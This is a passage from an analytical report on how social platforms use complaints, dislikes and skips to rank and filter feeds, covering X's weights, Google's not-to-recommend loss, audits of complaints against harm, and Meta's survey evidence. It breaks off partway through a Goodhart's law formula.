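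X's weights penalize a block less than a tap on "not interested", although blocking someone is more drastic, so they don't rank actions by seriousness. Blocks may be more common, or X may have found that they often follow quarrels that have little to do with the post. Each weight reflects both how often people take an action and how much X minds it, and the published number doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

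### Calibration of rare events

A prediction is calibrated if the event happens as often as the model predicts. For example, among impressions with a predicted report probability of 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 10,000 should lead to a report. A weighted sum needs calibrated predictions because it adds the report term to the others, so the size of each term affects the result. Calibration isn't necessary if the model is only used to sort posts by their likelihood of being reported.

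Large weights magnify prediction errors. Overestimating the probability of a like by 0.0003 raises the score by 0.00015, but the same error in the probability of a report lowers it by 0.07, enough to push the post in the example well down the ranking.

These errors are also harder to detect. To measure a rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value, an analyst needs roughly 100 events. That takes about 2,000 impressions for a like rate of 5%, but a million for a report rate of 1 in 10,000. A large platform collects a million impressions quickly, but perhaps not for posts in a minority language or on an unusual subject. The model may also have had less data to learn from for those posts.

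If the model doubles every report probability, halving the weight corrects the scores. Errors that vary between posts do more damage because no single weight can correct them. TikTok's unweighted survey model, for example, predicted only about a quarter of the objections to sexual content among reluctant respondents. In the worked example, an error of that size would give a report probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.0004, and the post would score 0.030 instead of -0.040.

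Training methods can introduce calibration errors of their own. Because most impressions end without a report, engineers may save computing time by keeping every report and only a small share of the other impressions. If they keep 1%, an event that happens once in 10,000 impressions appears about once in 101 training examples. The model's prediction q then needs converting back to a true probability p, where s is the share of non-report examples kept:

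p = s × q ÷ (s × q + 1 - q)

Without this step, the report term in the example would be about -2.3, which would outweigh everything else. Engineers might notice and shrink the weight until the feed looked reasonable again, but the new weight would be wrong once somebody changed the sampling rate.

Ranking adds a further bias. X's software gathers a few thousand candidates and shows 35 of them, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Posts rank higher when the model underestimates their probability of being reported, so these posts will be over-represented among those shown. Even a model that is accurate on average over all candidates can therefore underestimate reports on the posts people see. An operator should check calibration on the posts it shows, both overall and separately by language, topic and type of user.

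### Setting the weights

There is no standard way to choose the weights. Cunningham and colleagues explain that platforms often want the weights that maximise long-term retention, but experiments to find them would have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Past data gives more precise estimates, but unrecorded differences between users and sessions will bias them.

A ranking change can raise activity in the short term but lower it in the long term. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, such as the penalties for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements. In results from 2019, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users after a month. After two years, they were less active than other users. Quality terms aren't negative feedback, but an operator who judges a penalty for predicted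 reports by a month of activity could similarly reject one that would raise activity in the long term.

Facebook faced a more direct choice in 2020 between reducing objectionable content and keeping up visits, according to The New York Times' *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker penalty on a larger set of posts. This left more of the objectionable content in the feed, but visits did not fall, and the company approved it. The model's predictions had worked in both tests, but Facebook limited their effect on the feed to avoid losing visits.

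Facebook also built a model, p(dislike), to estimate the probability that a user would dislike a post. According to reports on internal documents disclosed in 2022, the model raised the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. If those figures are right, using predictions of individual dislike also reduced a type of content that Facebook worried about for other reasons. The survey result is the weaker evidence, since "worth your time" is a low standard. An operator also can't assume that dislike and harm will fall together, since Meta's 2026 survey model for Reels reduced low ratings far more than rule violations.

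### Training a model on what not to recommend

A penalty in the ranking formula can only reorder posts that have already been retrieved. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, worked on the earlier retrieval stage at Google. Their model uses the sequence of items a user has interacted with to pick a few hundred candidates from a huge collection. Models of this kind are usually trained only on positive interactions, so they learn to predict what a user might want next but not what to avoid.

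The model represents the user and each item as a list of numbers, or vector. Multiplying the two vectors together element by element and adding up the results gives the item's logit, z, which is higher when the item suits the user better. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(item) = exp(z of the item) ÷ sum over all items of exp(z)

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. For an item the user liked, the usual loss is -log p, which falls as p rises. For a disliked item, the obvious approach is to reverse the sign and use w × log p, where w is a positive weight. This loss falls as p falls, so training makes the item less likely to appear.

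The problem is what happens once p is already small. The derivative of the loss shows how strongly training pushes on the model:

derivative of w × log p with respect to p = w ÷ p

As p approaches zero, this grows without limit. Wang and colleagues call the effect gradient blow-up and avoid it with a "not-to-recommend" loss, which rewards the model for the probability of *not* recommending the item:

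not-to-recommend loss = -w × log(1 - p)

derivative with respect to p = w ÷ (1 - p)

This derivative approaches w as p approaches zero, so it stays finite. But training does not change p directly. It changes the vectors, which change the logit, which changes p. For a softmax, the derivative of p with respect to the item's own logit is p × (1 - p). Multiplying each derivative above by that amount gives the push on the logit:

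push from w × log p = (w ÷ p) × p × (1 - p) = w × (1 - p)

push from -w × log(1 - p) = (w ÷ (1 - p)) × p × (1 - p) = w × p

The table gives both derivatives for three example values of p, with w set to 1. A positive derivative means training lowers p or the logit.

| p | w × log p: with respect to p | w × log p: with respect to the logit | -w × log(1 - p): with respect to p | -w × log(1 - p): with respect to the logit |
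|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 1.0001 | 0.0001 |

Neither derivative with respect to the logit exceeds w, but the reversed loss keeps pushing at almost full strength on an item the model already has almost no chance of recommending. Because log p has no lower limit, training can keep reducing the loss by lowering that one logit, which distorts vectors that other users and items share. The gradient of the not-to-recommend loss shrinks as the item becomes unlikely, so training can improve something else.

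A negative label pushes an item's logit down with a strength of p, the item's predicted probability, while an ordinary positive label pulls it up with a strength of 1 - p. Each strength is multiplied by the label's weight. At p = 0.0001 and equal weights, a like changes the logit about 10,000 times as much as a dislike. Any single item in a huge collection tends to have a small p, so negative labels may need much larger weights to have an effect. Wang and colleagues tune the weights according to how strong the feedback is, how common it is and how large its loss is compared with the loss from positive labels.

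They also considered two alternatives to the not-to-recommend loss. One is reinforcement learning with a negative reward for disliked items, but with so many items the gradient may still blow up, even after the usual corrections. The other treats a disliked item as one of the wrong answers when the model trains on a nearby item that the user liked, and gives it extra weight. This ties what the model learns from the dislike to what it learns from the like, whereas the not-to-recommend loss keeps the two separate, so engineers can adjust one without changing the other.

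Training on a dislike can reduce recommendations of similar items as well as the disliked one. Similar items tend to have similar vectors, and the easiest way to lower the disliked item's logit is to move the user's vector away from that item's vector, which lowers the logits of similar items too. The same network computes every user's vector, so people with similar histories will also get fewer of those items.

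### Google's live results

Wang and colleagues tested the new loss in 2023 on a short-form content platform with billions of users. On the homepage, they compared a retrieval model that ignored dislikes with three ways of using them.

| Use of dislikes in the retrieval model | Change in dislike rate |
|---|---|
| As an input only | -0.34% (not significant) |
| Remove disliked items from the history the model reads | -0.84% |
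| As an input and as training labels | -2.44% |

A model that receives dislikes only as an input is still trained only to predict what users will enjoy. Adding dislikes as labels also trains it to avoid similar items. In one paper, repeat dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%, and simulated users also saw fewer recommendations like the one they had rejected.

The changes were smaller in the platform's immersive feed, where dislikes fell by 1.10% and repeat dislikes of a creator fell by 7.10%. Another model's estimate of how much unsatisfying content people watched fell by 0.35%, with no change in satisfying content.

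Training a model to avoid dislikes should reduce them, so the fall in dislikes is limited evidence that users were better off. Dismissals are more useful evidence because the new training did not include them. The number of users who dismissed a recommendation fell by 2.05%, while the number of viewers fell by 0.14%, so most of the drop in dismissals did not come from people leaving.

The effects are modest partly because ranking models and other software later in the pipeline already responded to negative feedback, so the experiment measured only what better retrieval added. An operator without such safeguards might see a larger change, or might do better to start with ranking.

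### Learning from skips and other ambiguous signals

In a separate experiment in the immersive feed, Wang and colleagues used skipped videos as negative labels because they expected skips to cover more of what a user doesn't want than the rarer dislikes. The platform's measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%, the variety of recommendations rose by 0.88%, and repeat skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%.

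The number of people who spent at least an hour a day on the platform also rose, by 0.61%. The paper reports this as a benefit, but it may be a harm for someone who is losing sleep to the feed. Training on skips can remove the boring videos that would have prompted a person to stop. An operator who adopts this method to reduce harm should check its effect on the heaviest users separately.

Skips are so common that they can affect training more than dislikes do, even with a small weight. Suppose a user skips 200 videos for each one they dislike, and the engineer gives a skip 2% of the weight of a dislike (both numbers are illustrative). For items with the same p, the total push from skips will still be four times that from dislikes. Engineers should therefore work out how much each signal contributes to training as a whole, rather than only comparing the weights of single events.

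Survey models like those at TikTok and Meta predict how every user would answer a specific question, so their signal is denser than dislikes and less ambiguous than skips.

X's main problem in 2026 was that it treated replies as a positive signal, though some expressed displeasure. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August, which found that replies made up 6.8% of interactions but had an outsized effect on the feed. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. An angry reply gives a post the same five points as a friendly one.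 At the August weights, the penalty for reports would cancel that gain only if a provocative post drew at least one extra report for every 47 extra replies.

X gave replies more weight on some posts instead of adding another penalty. It raised the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts where the author and viewer follow each other. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but the code adds 15 to the existing 5, a fourfold increase. He said the change had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, but this figure is a former executive's statement, not a published experiment. Engadget's reporter saw no such improvement in their own feed, though that is only one person's experience.

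Mick describes labels that X added in November for posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says a post with the reply label gets no points for predicted replies. X has also built, but not switched on, a 70% cut for posts from strangers that get more than seven reposts per 100 likes, a pattern named "negativity" in its code. A high ratio may well mean that people are sharing a post to criticise it, but it could also come from posts such as missing-person notices, which people may share without liking.

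### Retrieval or ranking

Using negative feedback in the ranking stage is simpler. Engineers can change a weight without retraining a model, see how many points each prediction contributes, and reverse the change if it goes wrong. The ranker can also use more detailed information about each post because it scores far fewer posts.

A ranking penalty for negative feedback can only reorder the candidates that retrieval supplies. Suppose 450 of 500 candidates resemble posts the user has repeatedly rejected (illustrative numbers). The penalty will put the other 50 at the top, and after those the feed will go back to what the user disliked. The operator needs to change retrieval so that similar posts no longer crowd out better ones.

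A user who taps "not interested" will expect to see a difference soon. To save computing, however, X can reuse a list of scored posts for three minutes. If the user refreshes the feed within that time, the new page may rely on scores that the model calculated before the tap. An operator can prevent this by discarding the stored list after any explicit negative feedback. This adds little computation because such feedback is rare.

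### Penalty or hard filter

A penalty lets other predictions outweigh a likely complaint. In the worked example, the post with a report probability of 0.0004 scored -0.040. If the predicted probability of a reply were doubled, the score would rise to 0.010 and the post could appear. This is reasonable for matters of taste, where an occasional unwelcome post is acceptable in exchange for an interesting feed. It is harder to defend for a video that encourages self-harm, because extra replies don't help the person it hurts.

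A filter removes a post regardless of its other merits. Before ranking, X filters out posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted and posts containing words the viewer has muted. Someone who blocks an account has asked not to see its posts, and a high predicted chance that they would reply shouldn't override that request. Facebook treats a less definite request less strictly. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains that "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it.

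Filters that depend on a prediction are riskier, because a small error near the cut-off determines whether anyone can see the post. X limits the damage by varying how strict its filters are. A separate visibility system can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it, and it applies 26 more checks to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Some of those checks use spam classifiers that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch more legitimate posts. Wrongly hiding a post matters less to the viewer when they haven't chosen to follow the account that posted it.

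A predicted report alone is a poor basis for filtering a post. The prediction doesn't distinguish reports of threats from reports of opinions the viewer dislikes, so a strict cut-off would remove some unpopular but harmless posts. Operators can send posts with a high predicted probability of a report to a reviewer or a specialised classifier, and filter them only if that check finds a problem. Some researchers also propose limiting the rate of unwanted items, with a statistical guarantee that the limit holds.

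### One user's feed or everyone's

The penalties in X's formula apply only to the viewer whose actions are being predicted, as Social Media Today writes, but a complaint can still affect other people. According to Antipov, comments in X's code say that a reaction mainly influences recommendations to people who behave similarly. Reports may also feed into moderation and safety systems outside the formula, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out, so the code does not show that coordinated reporting has no effect.

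Operators can deliberately extend the effect of negative feedback to other users by adding it up for each post or account, as Facebook did in 2022 to identify low-quality sources. This protects people who have not yet seen the post, but it also makes brigading more effective. Brigading achieves less when feedback changes only the feed of the person who gave it. As another safeguard, X's ranking system counts a negative action only if the post appeared in that person's home feed, so a crowd that follows a link from a group chat to report a post shouldn't have the same influence.

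These protections work badly for harm to people other than the viewer. If someone posts a stranger's home address and few viewers mind, the model will predict few reports and the post will keep its place in their feeds. The stranger may learn of the post through a friend's link, and a report made through that link would not count towards ranking. Even if it did, it would mainly affect the feeds of the stranger and similar users, while the harm comes from the post appearing in other people's feeds. Such reports, however few, need to go to a reviewer who can remove the post for everyone.

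## Checking how far complaints match harm

An operator can't tell from complaints alone how much harm goes unreported. Someone has to judge whether impressions that drew no complaint did harm, and compare them with those that drew one. This audit measures precision, the share of complaints that concern harmful impressions, and recall, the share of harmful impressions that lead to a complaint.

### How to run the audit

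Suppose a platform serves a million impressions, 1% of them harmful. Users complain about 1% of the harmful impressions and 0.02% of the harmless ones. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

| | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 198 | 989,802 | 990,000 |
| Total | 298 | 999,702 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 100 out of 298, or about a third, and recall is 1%. A harmful impression is 50 times as likely to draw a complaint as a harmless one, but harmless impressions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so they still produce most of the complaints. A complaint raises the probability that an impression was harmful from 1% to 34%, while the absence of a complaint lowers it only to 0.99%.

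Precision also depends on how much harm there is. If the platform replaced nine tenths of the harmful impressions with harmless ones, and users kept complaining about each kind at the same rate, they would send about 210 complaints, only ten of them about harm. Precision would fall to 5%, even though the feed was much safer.

In practice the operator starts with only the bottom row of the table. A simple random sample of 10,000 impressions would contain about 100 harmful ones but only three complaints, so it is more efficient to sample complaints and quiet impressions separately. Reviewers can judge all 298 complaints, plus 10,000 impressions drawn at random from the rest, of which about 99 will be harmful. Then:

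recall = harmful complaints ÷ (harmful complaints + quiet impressions × share of the quiet sample judged harmful)

recall = 100 ÷ (100 + 999,702 × 0.0099) = about 1%

With a sample of this size, chance alone would usually leave the estimate somewhere between 0.8% and 1.2%.

The sample should be drawn from impressions rather than items, so that a video with a million views counts for more than one with ten. It should include impressions of items the platform has since deleted, or the worst ones will be missing. Reviewers shouldn't know which impressions drew complaints, because they may be more likely to see harm in those.

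Small errors by reviewers matter a great deal when harm is rare. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless impressions harmful, they will add about 99 false cases to the 99 real ones in the quiet sample. The audit's estimate of harm will then be twice the true amount, and its estimate of recall will be roughly half the true value. A second reviewer can quickly recheck all of the roughly 200 impressions that the first judged harmful. Finding harm that the first reviewer missed takes more work, because the second must recheck a sample of the thousands judged harmless.

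An overall figure can also hide large differences between harms. In the example at the start of this report, users complained about 1.4% of the harm from the shocking video but only 0.05% of the harm from the diet video. An operator who uses complaints to compare types of content needs a separate recall for each type.

Cunningham and colleagues note that labels from outside reviewers may not capture the experience of harassment, which can depend on the user's relationship to the harasser or on stress the user is already under. An auditor can therefore also survey some of the people who received the sampled impressions, asking about each item. Neither method works on single impressions when harm builds up slowly, so in that case it makes more sense to sample users and examine several weeks of each person's feed.

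### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from a survey of Instagram users, although it relied on users' descriptions of their experiences and covered the whole app, not just recommendations. Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant on Instagram from 2019 to 2021, gave the results to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). He said that 51% of users surveyed had had a negative experience in the past week. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down.

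The 51% comes from a 2021 survey based on Meta's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). It was a user-level survey, which means it covered each person's overall experience over a period instead of one item. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, it covered almost 240,000 users and 22 kinds of online harm. But slides from Meta (2024), made public as a court exhibit, show that the 22 issues included app crashes, trouble posting a picture, too many advertisements and too small an audience for one's own posts. Someone whose app crashed had a bad experience but has no post to report. The 51% therefore overstates how many people suffered harm, and the 1% may understate how often people report harmful content.

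The 51% figure would have been higher if the survey had asked everyone about all 22 issues. Each person answered questions about only five, chosen at random, and 51.6% had experienced at least one of those five in the past week.

People also responded in ways other than reporting, most often by blocking or muting the account, and next most often by closing Instagram. An audit that counts only reports will miss most of the explicit negative feedback, and closing the app looks like the end of any other visit in the logs.

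An operator also can't attribute everything in the survey to the recommender. Among people who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages, and the share was 73.1% for contact from fake accounts. Of those who had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, 31.9% saw it in the main feed or in Stories, Instagram's short-lived posts. A change to ranking could affect those sightings but would do little about messages.

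The results for teenagers show how a percentage can mislead when its denominator is misstated. In October 2021 Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past seven days. Bejar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, explains that the 24.4% was a share of those who had had some bad experience, not of everyone that age. Since 54.1% of the age group reported at least one issue, about 13% of the whole group had received unwanted advances, the figure Meta's researchers later gave him.

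### TRIPS and the limits of self-reports

Meta already had a regular survey of Facebook and Instagram users, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS). For each problem, such as bullying or nudity, TRIPS measured what percentage of people had experienced it in the last seven days, what percentage had heard of it happening to others, and how intense the experience was for those who had it. People could also answer that something had happened more than seven days ago, an option Meta included to reduce over-reporting, because they might otherwise report an older experience as recent. BEEF used the same answer options but asked about a wider range of problems, since TRIPS concentrated on those that Meta's rules already addressed.

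Complaints are a poor measure of how severe a harm is, and severity can change when frequency doesn't. In a 2020 experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, Instagram found that recent changes to the product had made bullying less severe, according to users, but no less common. A count of reports could easily have missed that improvement.

Meta also tracked prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking its rules. In the same email, Bejar asked Zuckerberg how much of what users experienced as harassment or racism broke a rule, because nobody at the company knew. He suggested the share might be in the single digits, as a percentage. If so, prevalence could fall while most of the bad experiences users had continued.

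Meta's managers have questioned the surveys themselves. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) quotes a 2025 deposition in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". A Meta spokesperson added that the figure on nude images came from asking users, not from reviewing posts. People do misremember dates, and they disagree about whether something like a beach photograph counts as unwanted nudity. But a review of posts can't establish whether the people who saw them wanted to. It would be more concerning if the two methods showed opposite trends, which an operator can check by running both regularly.

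### Harm without complaint

Some content hurts people who enjoy it or look for it. A person with an eating disorder may search for diet videos, watch them to the end and answer "I like it" on a survey. Neither complaints nor satisfaction surveys will reveal this harm, so an auditor has to compare the person's feed with outside knowledge, such as a clinician's view of what worsens the disorder.

Other harm doesn't come from a particular item. A user who loses an hour of sleep to infinite scroll, for example, has no post to report. In August 2026 Bejar testified in a case that a group of US states had brought against Meta. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that he described autoplay, like counts and infinite scroll as "inherently unsafe for teenagers".

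Harm can also build up from posts that are individually unobjectionable. In the BEEF survey, 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week, compared with 14.6% of boys. Of all respondents who had felt this, 15.5% knew the poster offline. Few people would report a friend's holiday photographs, so complaints probably miss much of this harm.

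Complaints about misinformation come largely from people who don't believe it, because someone has to doubt a claim before complaining that it is false. Asking users directly may not help, since Cunningham reports that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". An audit of this type of harm needs reviewers who can check the facts.

Reviewers of the sampled impressions should consider harm to anyone shown or named in a post, as well as to its viewers. They may still be unable to tell whether an intimate picture was posted with consent, so an operator also needs a way for people without an account to report a post.

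Finally, some users recognise that something has hurt them but don't report it because they are too young to know how, are ashamed, or are convinced it would be pointless. Bejar's teenage daughter told him it was natural for her car videos to attract a lot of hate once they had 100,000 views. She had also blocked boys who sent her unsolicited sexual pictures, and told Bejar that boys kept sending them because being blocked was the only consequence.

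Sometimes harm goes unreported because of the reporting tool itself. Bejar testified that in September 2023 neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way for a minor to tell Instagram that a conversation contained unwanted sexual advances. In his earlier job, his team had rewritten Facebook's reporting questions with teenagers' help to ask what was happening, how the person felt and how strongly. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the questions after starting them rose from 11% to 82%, even though there were more steps. These figures leave out everyone who never opened the tool, but they suggest that many young people will describe a problem if the options match it.

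Bejar wants regulators to make companies publish how many people start a report, how many give up at each step and how many reports lead to a removal. Operators could track the same figures in their own audits to see whether a fall in complaints came from fewer people starting a report or from more people giving up before finishing one.

### Complaints without harm

Users may have made the 198 complaints about harmless impressions in the worked example for many reasons, such as disliking a post's politics, finding it dull or having a film spoiled by it. Using these complaints to adjust that user's own feed does little damage, because the user gets fewer posts they didn't want. Counting them as harm is a mistake, because measured harm would then rise in a month when posts were duller but no more dangerous.

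Complaints that come from hostility to a group are worse than noise because they can themselves lead to harm. If users report pictures of same-sex couples more than similar pictures of other couples, as some did with the *EastEnders* still, a system trained on their reports will hide one group's posts from other people. An auditor can look for this by taking posts that reviewers judged harmless and comparing complaint rates by who appears in them. For example, wedding photographs of same-sex couples should draw complaints at about the same rate as those of other couples.

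Platforms' decisions give a rough idea of how often their rules justify a complaint. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, by Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, cites YouTube's transparency report as showing that YouTube removes about 37% of the videos that users flag. This figure counts each video once, however many times users flagged it. It isn't comparable with the 2% on Instagram, which comes from users' answers about reports of any kind. According to Bejar, well over 90% of the issues people reported on Facebook in the years up to 2015 broke no rule.

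Some of those nine in ten people may still have been harmed, because a moderator who rejects a flag has decided only that the item doesn't break a rule, and the rules cover less than users object to. According to a slide that Bejar released, a 2018 Facebook study found that users rated borderline content as harmful as content that broke the rules. Moderators may also lack the context that makes an item hurtful. For example, a picture of a party may hurt a classmate who wasn't invited but look innocent to everyone else. Bejar's team found that in half of the cases that teenagers described as their most intense bad experiences, the content seemed benign to outsiders.

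The poster's intentions aren't a reliable guide to harm either. When Facebook asked people whose posts had been reported, 90% said they hadn't meant to upset anyone, 6% said they had known the post might upset people, and 4% said they had wanted to provoke. Even if they all answered honestly, a post can hurt someone when no harm was intended, although a private explanation may then be a better response than a penalty.

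A platform may uphold a flag on a post that broke a rule but hurt no one, or reject a flag on a harmful post that broke no rule. Removal rates therefore measure how often flagged posts break the platform's rules. To measure what share of complaints identify harm, an auditor has to judge a sample of both upheld and rejected complaints again, using a definition of harm instead of the platform's rules.

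Users file some complaints about harmless posts because they have no better option. When Bejar's team let teenagers say that someone was merely being annoying, fewer reports needed a moderator's attention. Adding such options takes little effort, can raise the precision of the remaining reports, and leaves moderators more time for the serious ones.

### Low quality and sensitive content

Complaints and user preferences identify some kinds of bad content better than others. Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as misleading headlines, spam and scams, from sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and extremely partisan politics. Low-quality content attracts clicks but disappoints people, and platforms that show less of it usually keep more users over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style,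 watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months.

Sensitive content is different because platforms often lose users when they reduce it, according to Cunningham, and people frequently say in surveys that they like it. Platforms limit it anyway, partly out of principle and partly because it causes trouble with advertisers, app stores, regulators and the press. He estimates that moderation often makes up about 5% of their total costs, although sensitive content usually changes retention by around 0.1% or less.

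The public evidence for the effect on retention is thin. Cunningham cites a 2023 academic study in which filtering out the most toxic 7% of Facebook content cut consumption by 20%, but he finds the results odd and doubts the method. His text also claims a positive correlation between sensitivity and retention, while his summary table shows no correlation. Even if there is no correlation, a platform can't rely on losing users as a warning that its feed has become abusive.

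His claim about preferences has a direct consequence for ranking. Suppose that what users say they want has a correlation of 0.2 with sensitivity, both follow a normal distribution, and the system shows only the tenth of items that users want most. (The correlation is illustrative.) Items in the top tenth of a normal distribution average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The average change in sensitivity is then:

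change in sensitivity = correlation × 1.755 = 0.2 × 1.755 = about 0.35 standard deviations

Ranking by preference would make the feed noticeably more sensitive without anyone intending it. It would leave sensitivity unchanged if the correlation between preference and sensitivity were zero, and reduce it only if the correlation were negative.

The same problem affects negative feedback. Users are quite likely to reject a misleading headline after clicking on it, so complaints and retention will usually both favor showing fewer such headlines. A viewer who sees an insulting political post that flatters their own side may neither complain nor leave. An operator who checks complaints against retention will find that they agree and may take this as confirmation that the post is harmless, even though both signals miss the same harm.

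Experimental results are more mixed than this argument might suggest. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by whether users were predicted to say a post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The p(dislike) model described earlier also reduced inflammatory content. Cunningham and colleagues report that signals such as the X button often correlate well with quality. The sign of the correlation seems to depend on the question and the content, so an operator should measure the correlation for each signal before relying on that signal. To do this, reviewers must rate a sample of items for sensitivity without seeing users' answers.

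### What Twitter users said they wanted

Smitha Milli and other researchers compared preference with engagement ranking in a survey experiment on Twitter in 2022. They showed people tweets from their own timelines, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and asked for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets of that type. Cunningham and colleagues report that the answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets.

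That difference is small. If the answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, a randomly chosen political tweet would get a lower rating than a randomly chosen tweet on another subject about 55% of the time. Many people wanted the political tweets they saw, but the engagement ranking showed political tweets to people who, on average, wanted tweets on other subjects more.

Engagement ranking can also affect which political content people see. According to Cunningham, Huszár and colleagues ran a separate experiment on Twitter comparing users with ranked and chronological feeds. Ranking amplified more partisan US media sources relative to centrist ones. In Meta's 2020 experiments, however, switching to a chronological feed raised the political share of what people saw by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram. Meta's normal ranking included many terms besides engagement, so this result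 doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement alone.

Ranking by stated preference would probably have its own side effects. A system that used answers like those in the Twitter survey would show less politics of every sort, including reports on corrupt local officials as well as insults. Cunningham also notes that misinformation often supports the viewer's political prejudices. People may well ask for more of it and for less of the accurate reporting that contradicts it, which would leave each side with a calmer but more one-sided feed. An operator could partly offset this by favouring posts that people on both sides value. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that drew a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality.

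### The dispute over who judges harm

Bejar told Zuckerberg that people experience racism and harassment rather than "perceive" them, and that the user is the "source of truth" about them. Half of the most intense bad experiences looked benign to outsiders, so it's hard to see who else could have identified them. Some engineers go further. Cunningham describes a common argument inside companies that users reveal their preferences through engagement, and that it is paternalistic for a company to judge quality.

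Both positions leave the judgement to users, but Bejar relies on what people say happened to them, while the engineers rely on what people do. If someone watches until three in the morning and then says that the app is ruining their sleep, Bejar's approach would count this as harm and the engineers' approach would not.

Critics of leaving the judgement to users reply that a platform can't avoid making it. In the Tech Policy Press interview, Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, argues that ranking political and health content by engagement isn't natural, and that declining to choose is also a choice. He recalls publishers telling Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. Critics can also point to the silent harms described above. Users can't report a deception they haven't noticed, and when a post reveals a stranger's address, the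 viewer giving feedback isn't the person harmed.

Defenders of user judgement argue that outside standards have a poor record too. Bejar warned in his email that rules lag behind behaviour, that borderline cases are extremely hard to settle and that heavy penalties risk punishing too much. Standards also reflect the interests of whoever writes them. Facebook was criticised in 2016 for using human judgement to choose trending topics, then shut down many projects that relied on it. By 2020 the company was telling engineers who worked on its main feed to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and refer only to what users preferred.

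The disagreement is strongest over children, whose own choices are given less weight. Bejar testified in 2026 that optional protections, such as Instagram's "quiet mode", were "designed to fail" because most people never switch them on. Meta denied the states' allegations and said it had tried to address the risks. Under cross-examination, Bejar agreed that his own teams had not solved any of the problems they worked on. A week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children, which ended the trial and settled the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Greene (2026) objected that the agreement was bad for all users and worst for the teenagers it was supposed to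 protect.

Bejar's own proposal combines the two approaches by having outsiders decide what to measure and what result is acceptable, while users supply the evidence. He wants regulators to require regular surveys and set a target that 90% of teenagers say they know what to do when something bad happens and that doing it helps. Companies that missed the target would pay a penalty.

That division works for harassment and distress, where the user knows most. It works less well where the user lacks the relevant facts, as with a false medical claim, or where someone else is harmed. In those cases the operator needs an outside judgement even if every viewer is content. An auditor can record the user's answer and the reviewer's decision separately for each sampled impression, then examine those where the two differ. If posts that reviewers pass upset users, the reviewers may be missing context.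 Someone should be able to say who is worse off, and how, when reviewers object to posts that users enjoy. Otherwise the objection may only reflect taste.

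## What happens to complaints once the system minimises them

An audit shows how well complaints match harm in the current feed. When an operator trains the system to reduce complaints, the feed changes, and the users, creators and reporting tools may change too. Complaints may then become a poor measure of harm, even if the audit found that they matched it well.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy. His remark is now known as Goodhart's law, usually in the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine when this is true. They write:

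proxy = goal + discrepancy

Here the goal is freedom from harm, the proxy is freedom from complaints, and the discrepancy is whatever makes the two differ, such as harm that nobody notices. Optimising harder means raising a threshold, m, and keeping only items whose proxy score exceeds it.

If the goal and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions, and the goal varies more, then for a high threshold:

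average goal of the items kept ≈ m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

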